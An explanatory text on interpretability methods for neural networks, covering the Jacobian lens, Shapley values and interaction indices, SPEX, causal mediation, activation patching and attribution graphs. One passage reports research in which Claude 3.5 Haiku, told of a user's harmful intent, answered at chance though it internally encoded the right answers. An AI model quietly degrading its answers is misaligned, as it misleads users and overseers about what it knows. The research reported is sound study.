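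These experiments show that a new word can convey a human concept, such as length or variety, to a machine. Teaching people a machine's concept is harder. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) attempted this with AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They extracted concepts from the network that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and chose positions that were typical examples of each. Four top grandmasters studied such positions and got better at solving them.

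This is encouraging evidence that people can learn some of a machine's unfamiliar knowledge. But there were only four players, all among the best in the world. Their better play also does not show that they learned the same concept as AlphaZero. They may have learned another pattern that leads to the same moves in those positions, just as counting 1s gives the same answers as comparing pairs. Or they may be like Beisbart's weather forecaster, who can sense what a network will predict but cannot explain it. Researchers could test for a shared concept by asking the players to pick out new examples of it, including positions where a similar concept would lead to a different move.

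### How the Jacobian lens turns activations into words

Several current tools translate activations directly into language without searching for individual features. The simplest, the *logit lens*, takes a language model's last step, which scores every possible next token, and applies it to the activations at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This works reasonably well near the end of a model but often produces nonsense at earlier layers, possibly because they represent the same content differently.

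In 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens corrects for the missing layers in three steps.

1. The researchers run the model on a text and calculate how a tiny change to each number at one layer would change each number at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The resulting table of slopes is a *Jacobian*.
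2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 texts. This leaves a single table J for each layer, which describes what its activations tend to make the model say across contexts.
3. To read a particular activation h, they multiply it by J, apply the model's own last step, and list the tokens with the highest scores.

This simplified example leaves out some rescaling. Suppose h = (2, 1) and the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers, so multiplying by J gives (1, 2). The last step scores "spider" as 3 times the second number, "ant" as 3 times the first, and "eight" as the sum of both. The J-lens gives "spider" a score of 6, and "ant" and "eight" 3 each. The logit lens uses (2, 1) without the swap, so it ranks "ant" first.

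If an activation makes a word more likely in half of all contexts and equally less likely in the other half, the effects cancel in the average and the lens does not detect them. A few positions with very noisy slopes can also distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the lens that sorts activations into clusters, fits a table to each, and gives little weight to the clusters that produce poor readings.

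The basic lens can also return only single tokens. If the vocabulary has no word for a feature, the lens can at best represent it with loosely related tokens, and may not represent it at all. The lens may miss a lot for this reason. When the researchers split a model's representation of a concept into a part the lens could express and a remainder, the remainder accounted for about 93% of the variation.

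### When a reading is wrong

The words the lens lists can be plausible but wrong, so Anthropic's researchers tested them by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". At the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the model's answer went from 8 to 6.

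If the exchange had made no difference, the reading would have been wrong about how the model got its answer. On 50 prompts of this kind, the exchange produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are far above chance, but in many cases either the word did not play the expected part or its direction captured too little of the feature. In another experiment, researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another across sixteen questions. The answers changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Replacing countries worked best, and replacing numbers worked poorly.

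The researchers also considered whether the "spider" direction might contain some of the answer "8". If it did, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth. Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animals, took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

A word can be present in the activations without explaining the behaviour in question. While the model read passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language the model named, and changed the famous author it chose from García Márquez to Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so the "Spanish" in its activations was not what made it write in Spanish.

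The opposite error is to assume that the model lacks whatever the lens does not show. Models can break lines of text at roughly the right width, which requires tracking the number of characters. The lens showed no numbers during this task, but they appeared when someone asked the model for the count.

A lens's readings also need to be better than those of simpler methods. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that, on small, older models, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers of one model and at 22 of 23 in another. This casts doubt on whether the J-lens's correction helps in every model, but not on the interventions in Claude. The lens could be useful even if Anthropic's broader theory, that the lens's words form a "workspace" for the model's reasoning, is wrong. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, also treats the technique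 and the theory separately.

The same problem is more severe for tools that write whole sentences, such as the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. A fluent description may reflect the prompt more than the activations. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which such tools helped AI agents predict a model's behaviour no better than reading the transcript did, and another in which the standard tests could be solved without looking inside the model. Anyone who reads the prompt about webs can guess "spider", but that guess doesn't identify which numbers inside the model to change to get the answer 6.

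## Feature interactions

Even a correct list of the features in a sentence or an activation doesn't show how they combine. In the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" express praise only together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use this sentence in *SPEX* to show that common attribution methods miss such combined effects, because they give each word one score and so credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment separately. An *interaction* is the difference between the joint effect of several features and the sum of their separate effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists drug combinations and protein binding among the subjects in which such joint effects are central.

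### Splitting an output into dividends

Suppose researchers can run a network with any set S of its features present and the others absent, and call the output v(S). The economist John Harsanyi introduced a way to split such outputs in game theory, where the features are players and v(S) is what a team earns. The *Harsanyi dividend* of S is what the whole set adds beyond the contributions of all its smaller subsets:

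I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

Here |S| is the number of features in S. For a single feature, the dividend is the output with that feature minus the output with none. For a pair it is

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The last term adds back the output with no features, because the two subtractions removed it twice. The dividends of all the subsets of S, including the empty one, add up to exactly v(S).

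The *Shapley value*, on which SHAP is based, reduces the dividends to one score per feature by sharing each dividend equally among its members:

φ(i) = Σ_{S containing i} I(S) / |S|

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, if the features are added one at a time in random order. Shapley values are popular because they are the only scores that meet four reasonable conditions. The scores sum to the total change in output, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets 0, and when the outputs of two models are added, each feature's scores are added too.

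### AND, OR and XOR

Three functions of two features illustrate what sharing credit between features hides. AND outputs 1 if both features are present, OR outputs 1 if at least one is, and XOR outputs 1 if exactly one is.

| | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Dividends of 1, 2 and the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, +1 | ½, ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1, −1 | ½, ½ |
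| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, −2 | 0, 0 |

Adding the second feature raises the output of AND from 0 to 1, while adding the first does the same for OR. Each feature is added first half the time and second half the time, so each scores ½ in both functions. Yet removing one feature lowers the output of AND to 0 and leaves the output of OR at 1. A loan applicant who is told that income and savings each contributed ½ therefore can't tell whether the bank required both or would have accepted either.

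A feature can have a Shapley value of 0 even when it affects the output through an interaction. Take XOR with both inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Whichever feature is added first raises the output by 1, and the second lowers it by 1. Each feature's contribution therefore averages 0 over the two orders, the same score as a feature that the function ignores, even though removing either one flips the output.

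The equality network behaves like XOR with four inputs. "Not alike" is scored as 1 and "alike" as 0, and absent inputs are set to 0. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), the network outputs "not alike" whenever an odd number of inputs is present. All four Shapley values are 0, but all fifteen dividends are nonzero: 1 for each single input, −2 for each pair, 4 for each triple and −8 for all four.

The interactions change if the features are the two distances d₁₂ and d₃₄ inside the network. On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), where both distances are 1, setting either one to 0 gives "not alike" and setting both to 0 gives "alike". The dividends are then 1, 1 and −2, as in XOR. The amount of interaction therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on the network.

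### The choice of an absent value

Most networks cannot process an input with a missing feature, so researchers have to choose how to represent its absence. Kang and colleagues use a special mask marker. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replace a word with a list of zeros, and a number such as a house's age with its average in the training data. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, delete the word.

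The choice can change every score. Suppose that an absent feature in the three functions above takes the values 0 and 1 equally often instead of being set to 0, and that v(S) is the average output. For AND, the output averages ¼ with neither feature fixed, ½ with one fixed at 1, and 1 with both fixed at 1. Each single feature then has a dividend of ¼, and the pair has a dividend of 1 − ½ − ½ + ¼ = ¼.

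| | Shapley value of each feature, absent = 0 | Shapley value of each feature, absent = average |
|---|---|---|
| AND | ½ | ⅜ |
| OR | ½ | ⅛ |
| XOR | 0 | −¼ |

The scores in the last column differ for the three functions, but two scores can't encode three dividends, so other functions will have identical scores. Both columns are correct. One compares the input with having neither feature, and the other compares it with a typical input. A reader can't interpret a score without knowing which comparison it uses. Some choices of what "absent" means also make the method miss part of the input. If "absent" means black, a pixel that is already black is the same whether present or absent, so it always scores 0, even in a picture of a black cat.

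A sentence full of mask markers may also be unlike anything in the network's training data, in which case v(S) partly measures how the network responds to damaged text.

### What a score fails to predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences from attribution scores are unsafe when the method is *complete* and *linear*: that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, and that changing a feature with a score of 0 would make no difference. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output for the absent values. It is linear in the paper's sense if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.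 Integrated Gradients adds up a network's slopes along a straight line from the absent values to the actual input.

An example with a single feature x, whose absent value is 0 and actual value is 1, shows why. Completeness requires the score for x to be the output at 1 minus the output at 0. Suppose model A outputs x, while model B outputs 3x until x reaches 0.5 and 2 − x after that. Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so both give x a score of 1. But raising x slightly above 1 raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. An applicant can therefore learn from the score that their income counted in their favour, but not whether a higher income would help.

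Neural networks with ReLU units can bend in this way between the absent value and the actual input. Bilodeau and colleagues use this to show that, for any two different behaviours near an input, there are two networks that each have one of the behaviours but receive identical scores. A user who has only the scores therefore cannot be sure of identifying the network's behaviour any better than by guessing at random. They also criticise an analysis of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

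This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but SHAP may still do well on many networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For example, one can test whether a slightly higher income would get the loan approved by entering that income into the model.

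Accounting for interactions better would not solve this problem, because models A and B have only one feature each. Dividends also compare only the presence and absence of a feature, not the values in between. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) does connect the failure of single scores with joint effects. It proves that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for whole groups can succeed there.

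### Scoring pairs of features

Reporting every dividend is rarely practical, so *interaction indices* score only sets up to a chosen size, usually single features and pairs. Each index therefore needs a rule for assigning the effects of larger sets to these scores. Tsai and colleagues point out that the four conditions that uniquely determine the Shapley value no longer determine a unique index once pairs are scored too. Three indices have become common.

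Dhamdhere and colleagues compare two of them on the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if absent. If c is 6, each feature adds 1 by itself, and all three together add another 6, for a total of 9. Two features have a joint effect only when the third is present.

The *Shapley interaction index* averages a pair's joint effect over different sets of other features. Here the joint effect is 0 without the third feature and 6 with it, so each pair scores 3. The *Shapley–Taylor index* for pairs gives each single feature its own dividend and divides the dividend of each larger set equally among the pairs inside it. Each pair here therefore scores 2. *Faith-Shap* uses the scores whose sums best predict the output across all possible sets of features, and the sums must match the output exactly for the empty set and the full set.

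| | Score of a single feature | Score of a pair | Sum of scores with one, two and three features present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index (with Shapley values for single features) | 3 | 3 | 3, 9, 18 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 2 | 1, 4, 9 |
| Faith-Shap | 0 | 3 | 0, 3, 9 |
| True output | | | 1, 2, 9 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index counts effects more than once. The index can also miss an interaction. For example, in a majority vote among three features, any two are enough to win, but the index gives every pair a score of 0.

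Tsai and colleagues make a similar criticism of Shapley–Taylor. In their example, eleven people each contribute 1 unit to a job that needs at least two workers, but every pair loses 0.1 units through friction. The natural score for a pair is about −0.1, and Faith-Shap gives −0.091. Shapley–Taylor gives +0.1, which wrongly suggests that the people get on well. It scores each individual 0 because a person alone produces nothing, so the total output of 5.5 is divided among the 55 pairs.

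Faith-Shap is the best of the three for predicting what happens when some features are missing. But in the three-feature example it scores each single feature 0, although each one adds 1 by itself. Shapley–Taylor scores each one 1, so the better index depends on whether the goal is to measure what a feature does alone or to approximate the network's behaviour over many inputs.

Tsai and colleagues used Faith-Shap to explain a model that classifies film reviews. In a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but the pair had a score of +0.818.

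### Whether networks use only a few interactions

Computing exact dividends requires running the network on every subset of the features. For 20 features, that is 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 runs, or about 29 hours at ten runs per second. For 100 words, it is infeasible. Sampling helps somewhat. Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs per review to estimate Faith-Shap scores for pairs among 15 words, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley–Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. But the number of possible interactions grows rapidly with text length, so methods for long inputs assume that nearly all of them are close to zero.

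Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has made the most ambitious case that feature interactions are the patterns a network uses. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proposed dividends as the measure of these patterns. Li and Zhang's *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reported only about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input in the networks it examined.

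Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that a network must have few salient interactions if three conditions hold: interactions among more than a certain number of features have no effect, the network on average becomes more confident as more of the input is visible, and its confidence doesn't fall too quickly when parts of the input are hidden. They tested the result on three language models by choosing ten words from each sentence as features, which gives 1,024 possible interactions. On average, 29 to 51 of these had at least 5% of the strength of the strongest one. The theorem's upper bounds averaged 184 to 293, so it explains only part of the sparsity. Between 10% and 15% of the sentences violated the second condition, but even those had fairly few salient interactions.

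The same paper lists cases in which the result fails. One is a network that checks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Ren and colleagues consider this untypical of classification, and they are probably right about tasks such as recognising dogs. But the equality network gives the same outputs as this one when its inputs are 0s and 1s, and comparing relations is not an unusual task. A second exception is OR. A network that recognises sky from any one of ten blue patches has 1,023 dividends, each +1 or −1, although one short phrase describes what it does. Zhang's group handles this by treating OR relations as a separate kind of interaction.

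Random noise is a third exception, and it is Kang and colleagues' main criticism of dividends. Computing the dividend of ten features requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error of about 0.01, the dividend has an error of about 0.32, which can hide a real effect. An earlier algorithm by some of the same researchers relied on dividends and failed in practice for this reason.

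It is also unclear how much a count of dividends shows. Zhang's group calls interactions "symbolic concepts", but a set of words whose joint removal changes an output need not match any category that a person can understand. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they set such cognitive issues aside, and that it is hard to call interactions the ultimate explanation of a network. The group has also used sparsity to choose the values that represent absent inputs in Shapley scores. When researchers choose values this way, finding few interactions is weaker evidence about the network, because they selected the values to produce that result.

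### Interactions in long prompts

SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, handles inputs of about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. Dividends are the weights on terms that switch on when all the features in a set are present. SPEX instead uses *Fourier coefficients*, the weights on terms that are +1 when an even number of the set's features are hidden and −1 when the number is odd. With these terms, errors average out instead of accumulating. SPEX chooses which features to hide using a code designed to correct errors in transmitted messages, so it can decode the few large coefficients from the model's outputs without searching through every combination of features.

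The number of interactions also depends on this choice. Describing the equality network's outputs on the input (1, 1, 1, 1) takes fifteen dividends but only two Fourier coefficients, a constant ½ and a term of −½ for all four inputs together. An AND of ten features has one dividend but 1,024 small Fourier coefficients. A claim that a network has few interactions is therefore always relative to the language used to describe them. The short Fourier description of the equality network also wrongly describes it as counting 1s, an explanation SPEX can't rule out from masked inputs and outputs alone.

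SPEX predicted the outputs of language models on randomly masked inputs up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. In one case, Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people on the track. The model should have agreed that there is no need to pull the lever, but it answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". These words come from the famous original puzzle, which suggests that the model was answering that puzzle instead of the one it was given. One could test this interpretation by rewriting the problem without those words.

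For an input of 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number about tenfold by exploiting a pattern in the interactions. When a set of features has a large coefficient, the sets that leave out one of its members usually have large ones too. On samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, this held for more than 80% of such subsets. ProxySPEX trains a collection of small decision trees, which are good at finding such patterns, to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs. It then extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients are enough to match the trees' accuracy.

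Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the trees do poorly when a large interaction has no smaller ones beneath it. The equality network is again an example, because its coefficient for all four inputs has no smaller interactions beneath it.

The same method works on parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated the attention heads of a Llama model as features and switched off different sets of them while the model answered history questions. Taking interactions into account let them remove more heads for the same loss of accuracy, and interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in the deeper layers. (A direct and an indirect path from the same input can interact too.)

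### Harm and refusal in an attention head

Some interactions inside a language model follow from its design. An attention head computes a score for how much one token should draw on an earlier one. It multiplies a list of numbers from the later token, the *query*, by a list from the earlier token, the *key*, and adds up the products. If each list is a sum of internal features, the score is a sum of terms that each pair one query feature with one key feature. For example, if a query feature has strength 2, a key feature has strength 1.5, and their pairing has weight −1, the term is −3. The term is 0 if either feature is 0, so it acts as an AND with a negative dividend.

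In a preliminary report of November 2025, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found such a term behind a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model correctly answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers added a sentence before each question suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

The attention heads that normally retrieve the right answer no longer reliably attended to it. The model still contained information about which answer was correct, since an internal feature that marks correct answers was more active on the right option in 93% of cases. Later stages of the model also did not flip a correct choice to a wrong one.

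In those heads, a query feature for "this question needs an answer" normally combines with the key feature for "correct answer" to raise attention to the right option. When harmful intent was stated, a query feature for refusing and redirecting the user also combined with key features for harm, which lowered attention. The interaction between the harm and refusal features was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features in such a head. The refusal feature's interaction with the "correct answer" feature was negligible, though it would have been the obvious explanation.

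Scoring each feature separately would have shown that refusal and harm each had some influence, but not that this effect requires both. Weakening the refusal feature restored most of the accuracy, as the explanation predicts. The explanation is incomplete because the refusal feature also interacted with parts of the activations that the researchers' features did not capture. The researchers also don't know how the behaviour arose. The base model, which had not yet been trained to be an assistant, answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statements.

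### How many variables people can combine

An explanation in terms of interactions is useful only if people can follow it, and both Kang and colleagues and Butler and colleagues list this as a limitation of their methods. Two decades earlier, Graeme Halford and three colleagues measured the difficulty in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They asked people to interpret graphs of statistical interactions, a task that is hard to split into smaller steps because all the variables have to be considered together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and people did no better than chance on a five-way interaction. Halford's team concluded that the limit is about four variables. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review of research on working memory, similarly reports that young adults can hold three to five meaningful items in mind.

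People who exceed the limit may not notice. Halford warned in a University of Queensland report (2005) that a worker with too many variables to consider may fall back on a simplified version of the task and make the wrong decision. A reader of a five-way interaction might likewise remember only that the five words are "important", which they could have learned from single scores.

The limit applies to the number of variables people must combine at once, not to the length of a list. Someone can read fifty two-word interactions one after another and understand each, though adding up their positive and negative effects is harder. The four-word interaction in the trolley problem is at the limit if a reader treats the words as unrelated variables. A reader who recognises them as "the usual trolley problem" will find the interaction much easier to understand, because the four words then count as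 one item.

A better choice of features can do the same for a network. The equality network has a four-way interaction between its inputs but only a two-way interaction between the distances d₁₂ and d₃₄, which most people can follow. However, its outputs for inputs of 0s and 1s do not show that these distances are the features to use.

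## Causal pathways

Finding out whether the equality network uses the distances d₁₂ and d₃₄ requires changing numbers inside it and observing the output. This treats the network as a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. Every input and activation is a variable, and the weights and ReLUs define the rules. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value instead of applying its rule, then computes everything after it as usual.

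### What interventions add

Researchers have often studied neural networks by training *probes*, small classifiers that read a property, such as sentence length, from the activations. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

If the two weights of −0.99 in the equality network were 0, all sixteen answers would still be correct. The third unit of the second hidden layer would still equal d₁₂, so a probe could read d₁₂ from it perfectly. But the output unit would multiply it by 0, so no intervention on it could change the answer. In the actual network, raising that unit from 0 to 1 on the input (0, 0, 1, 0) changes the answer from "not alike" to "alike". An intervention can therefore distinguish two networks that give the same probe results.

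Networks are also unusually well suited to causal research, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Researchers can run a network twice on the same input with only one activation changed. Medical researchers can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so they have to compare different patients, who may differ in other ways. Changing an activation shows whether it affects the output but not what it represents, so researchers still need evidence for the labels they give to internal features.

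### Direct and indirect effects

A change in a network's input can affect the output by several routes. In an example that Vig and colleagues borrow from medicine, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects the disease too. Aspirin is a *mediator*, a variable on a path between cause and effect. Any internal part of a network can be a mediator.

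Let x be the cause, m the mediator and y the outcome, and let x change from 0 to 1. Three comparisons separate the routes:

- The *total effect* is the change in y when x changes and m responds as usual.
- The *natural direct effect* is the change in y when x changes but m keeps the value it had before.
- The *natural indirect effect* is the change in y when x stays at 0 but m takes the value it would have had if x were 1.

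Suppose that m = x and y = m + x + m·x.

| | x | m | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural direct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Natural indirect | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, but the total effect is 3. The remaining 1 comes from the interaction term m·x, which depends on both paths and so can't be attributed to either one alone.

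Assigning the remainder to either path makes the parts add up, as *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) explains. The effect is then either 2 direct and 1 indirect, or 1 direct and 2 indirect. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland used the second split in 1992. It can be used to estimate, for example, how much of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. A theorem in Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which first appeared in 2001, amounts to the first split. It equates the total effect with the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, moving x back from 1 to 0 while m stays at 1 lowers y from 3 to 1, and 1 − (−2) = 3. A report that a third of the effect is indirect could therefore have said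 two thirds with equal justification.

The remainder also depends on the scale. In this example 1 + y equals (1 + m)(1 + x), so each path alone doubles 1 + y and both together quadruple it. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects add up to the total effect, with no remainder.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues applied these definitions to language models in 2020. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional increase in this ratio, about 93. To measure an indirect effect, they kept the word "nurse" but set some of the model's neurons to the activations they would have had with "man".

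To study attention heads, researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and replaced "she" with "he". Switching ten of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 to the attention patterns for "he" had as much effect as switching all of them. The heads acted nearly independently, in that the sum of their separate effects was close to their joint effect. By contrast, the separate effects of the model's neurons on these and similar sentences added up to 4.0, whereas changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3.

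Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. The scale may explain part of the gap between their separate and combined effects, because two neurons that each double the ratio score 1 apiece, but together they quadruple it and score 3. Still, the result is a reason not to rank neurons one at a time and expect the scores to account for the behaviour.

### Activation patching

The usual way to measure an indirect effect in a network is now *activation patching*. Mueller (2024) illustrates it in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with the agreement between subject and verb:

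1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The manager" and "The managers", which call for "is" and "are".
2. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of the part under study.
3. Run the model on "The manager" and record how strongly it favours "are" over "is".
4. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace that part's activation with the saved one and let the later parts respond.
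5. Compare the two results. The change is the part's indirect effect.

If the preference moves towards "are", the part carries information the model uses to choose the verb. Researchers can also use the same swaps to compare a network with a complete algorithm they already have in mind.

The result of patching depends on the pair of inputs. Suppose the equality network runs on (0, 0, 1, 0) and one patches its first hidden layer, one unit at a time, with activations from (1, 0, 1, 0). Only patching the first unit changes the answer, because only that unit differs between the two runs. With activations from (0, 1, 1, 0), only patching the second unit changes the answer. Both units help compute d₁₂, but each pair of inputs reveals only one of them.

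In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) ran a sound classifier on a recording of rain but patched in an activation from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. Patching the block of ordinary units in the first layer raised the classifier's score for "vacuum cleaner" from 0.002 to 7.753 and changed its answer. Patching the corresponding block in the second or third layer also changed the answer, so the experiment narrows the search to the early layers but doesn't single out one of them.

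Patching requires a separate run for every part. *Attribution patching* is a shortcut that estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one backward calculation of slopes:

estimated effect = slope of the output with respect to the activation × change in the activation

The estimate can fail where the network's response is nonlinear. On (1, 0, 1, 0), the equality network's total before the last ReLU is −1.98, so tiny changes leave the output at 0 and every slope is 0. The estimated effect of every unit is therefore 0, although setting the first hidden unit to 0 flips the answer.

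### From single paths to circuits

Ordinary patching changes a part's activation for everything that comes after it. *Path patching* passes the new activation along one chosen path, while all other paths carry the old one. In the equality network, the first hidden unit affects the output through the two units that compute the gap between d₁₂ and d₃₄, and through the unit that holds d₁₂ for the final subtraction. On (0, 0, 1, 0), the total before the last ReLU is 0.01, and raising the first hidden unit from 0 to 1 has these effects:

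| Path that carries the new activation | Total before the last ReLU | Change | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gap only | −0.99 | −1.00 | alike |
| Through the subtraction only | −0.98 | −0.99 | alike |
| Both | −1.98 | −1.99 | alike |

The changes in the total add up exactly, because the output unit takes a weighted sum of the two paths. But either path alone is enough to change the answer.

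Researchers assemble a *circuit* by repeating such tests. In the best-known early example, published in 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They worked backwards from the answer, "Mary", to find which attention heads affected it directly and which heads affected those. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name.

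Programs now do much of this work. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a typical procedure for the same task. It scores every connection between parts, ranks them, and tests circuits of sixteen sizes, from the single best connection up to all 32,491. The circuit is the smallest set that reaches 85% of the full model's faithfulness score. This score measures only behavioural faithfulness. (Several different circuits may also pass.)

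A circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. For the same model and task, a summary of faithfulness across all circuit sizes was 0.87 with one method and −0.97 with another. The highest-ranked connections may also not join up, leaving paths in the circuit that lead nowhere.

Joining links into a chain can also mislead. In a story Mueller retells, a hiker sees a boulder rolling down a mountain, ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to say the boulder saved the hiker's life. Something similar happens when x₁ rises from 1 to 2 on the equality network's input (1, 0, 1, 0). The wider gap adds 1 to the total before the last ReLU, but the subtraction grows by 0.99, so the total barely changes.

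A method that keeps only parts with a large effect on the output will miss many intermediate steps. For example, a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small language model, Pythia 70M, contained a feature for "the next number" with nothing leading into it. Mueller used the same method to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output, and found the missing steps. Early features detect particular numbers, later ones detect lists of numbers, and others detect lists that increase. But keeping every local link would make a circuit unreadable. Some of the features Mueller found also mainly reflected the many citations in the sample texts.

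### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, published in March 2025, Anthropic researchers Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a way to trace a language model's steps on a single prompt through internal features instead of whole attention heads. They first build a *replacement model*, in which artificial features stand in for the original model's blocks of neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's block and every later block. The researchers train the features to reproduce the blocks' outputs with only a few active at once, much as in a sparse autoencoder. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

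For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases, on a test that left out the easiest tokens. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term at every point to make up the difference, and keep the original model's attention patterns fixed. The error terms guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

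With attention fixed, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier activations. An *attribution graph* shows these contributions as arrows. If a feature with activation 2 has a weight of 0.5 into another feature, the arrow between them has strength 1. A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and error terms, in a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

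Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their introductory prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might get from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas, or it might use a memorised link between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin", but there is also a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

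The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected those for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made the model name things other than capitals. In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the intermediate state. They suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento".

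A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce that answer, so the model must have a step that turns a state into its capital. The swap does not show how much this step and the memorised link each contributed to the original answer.

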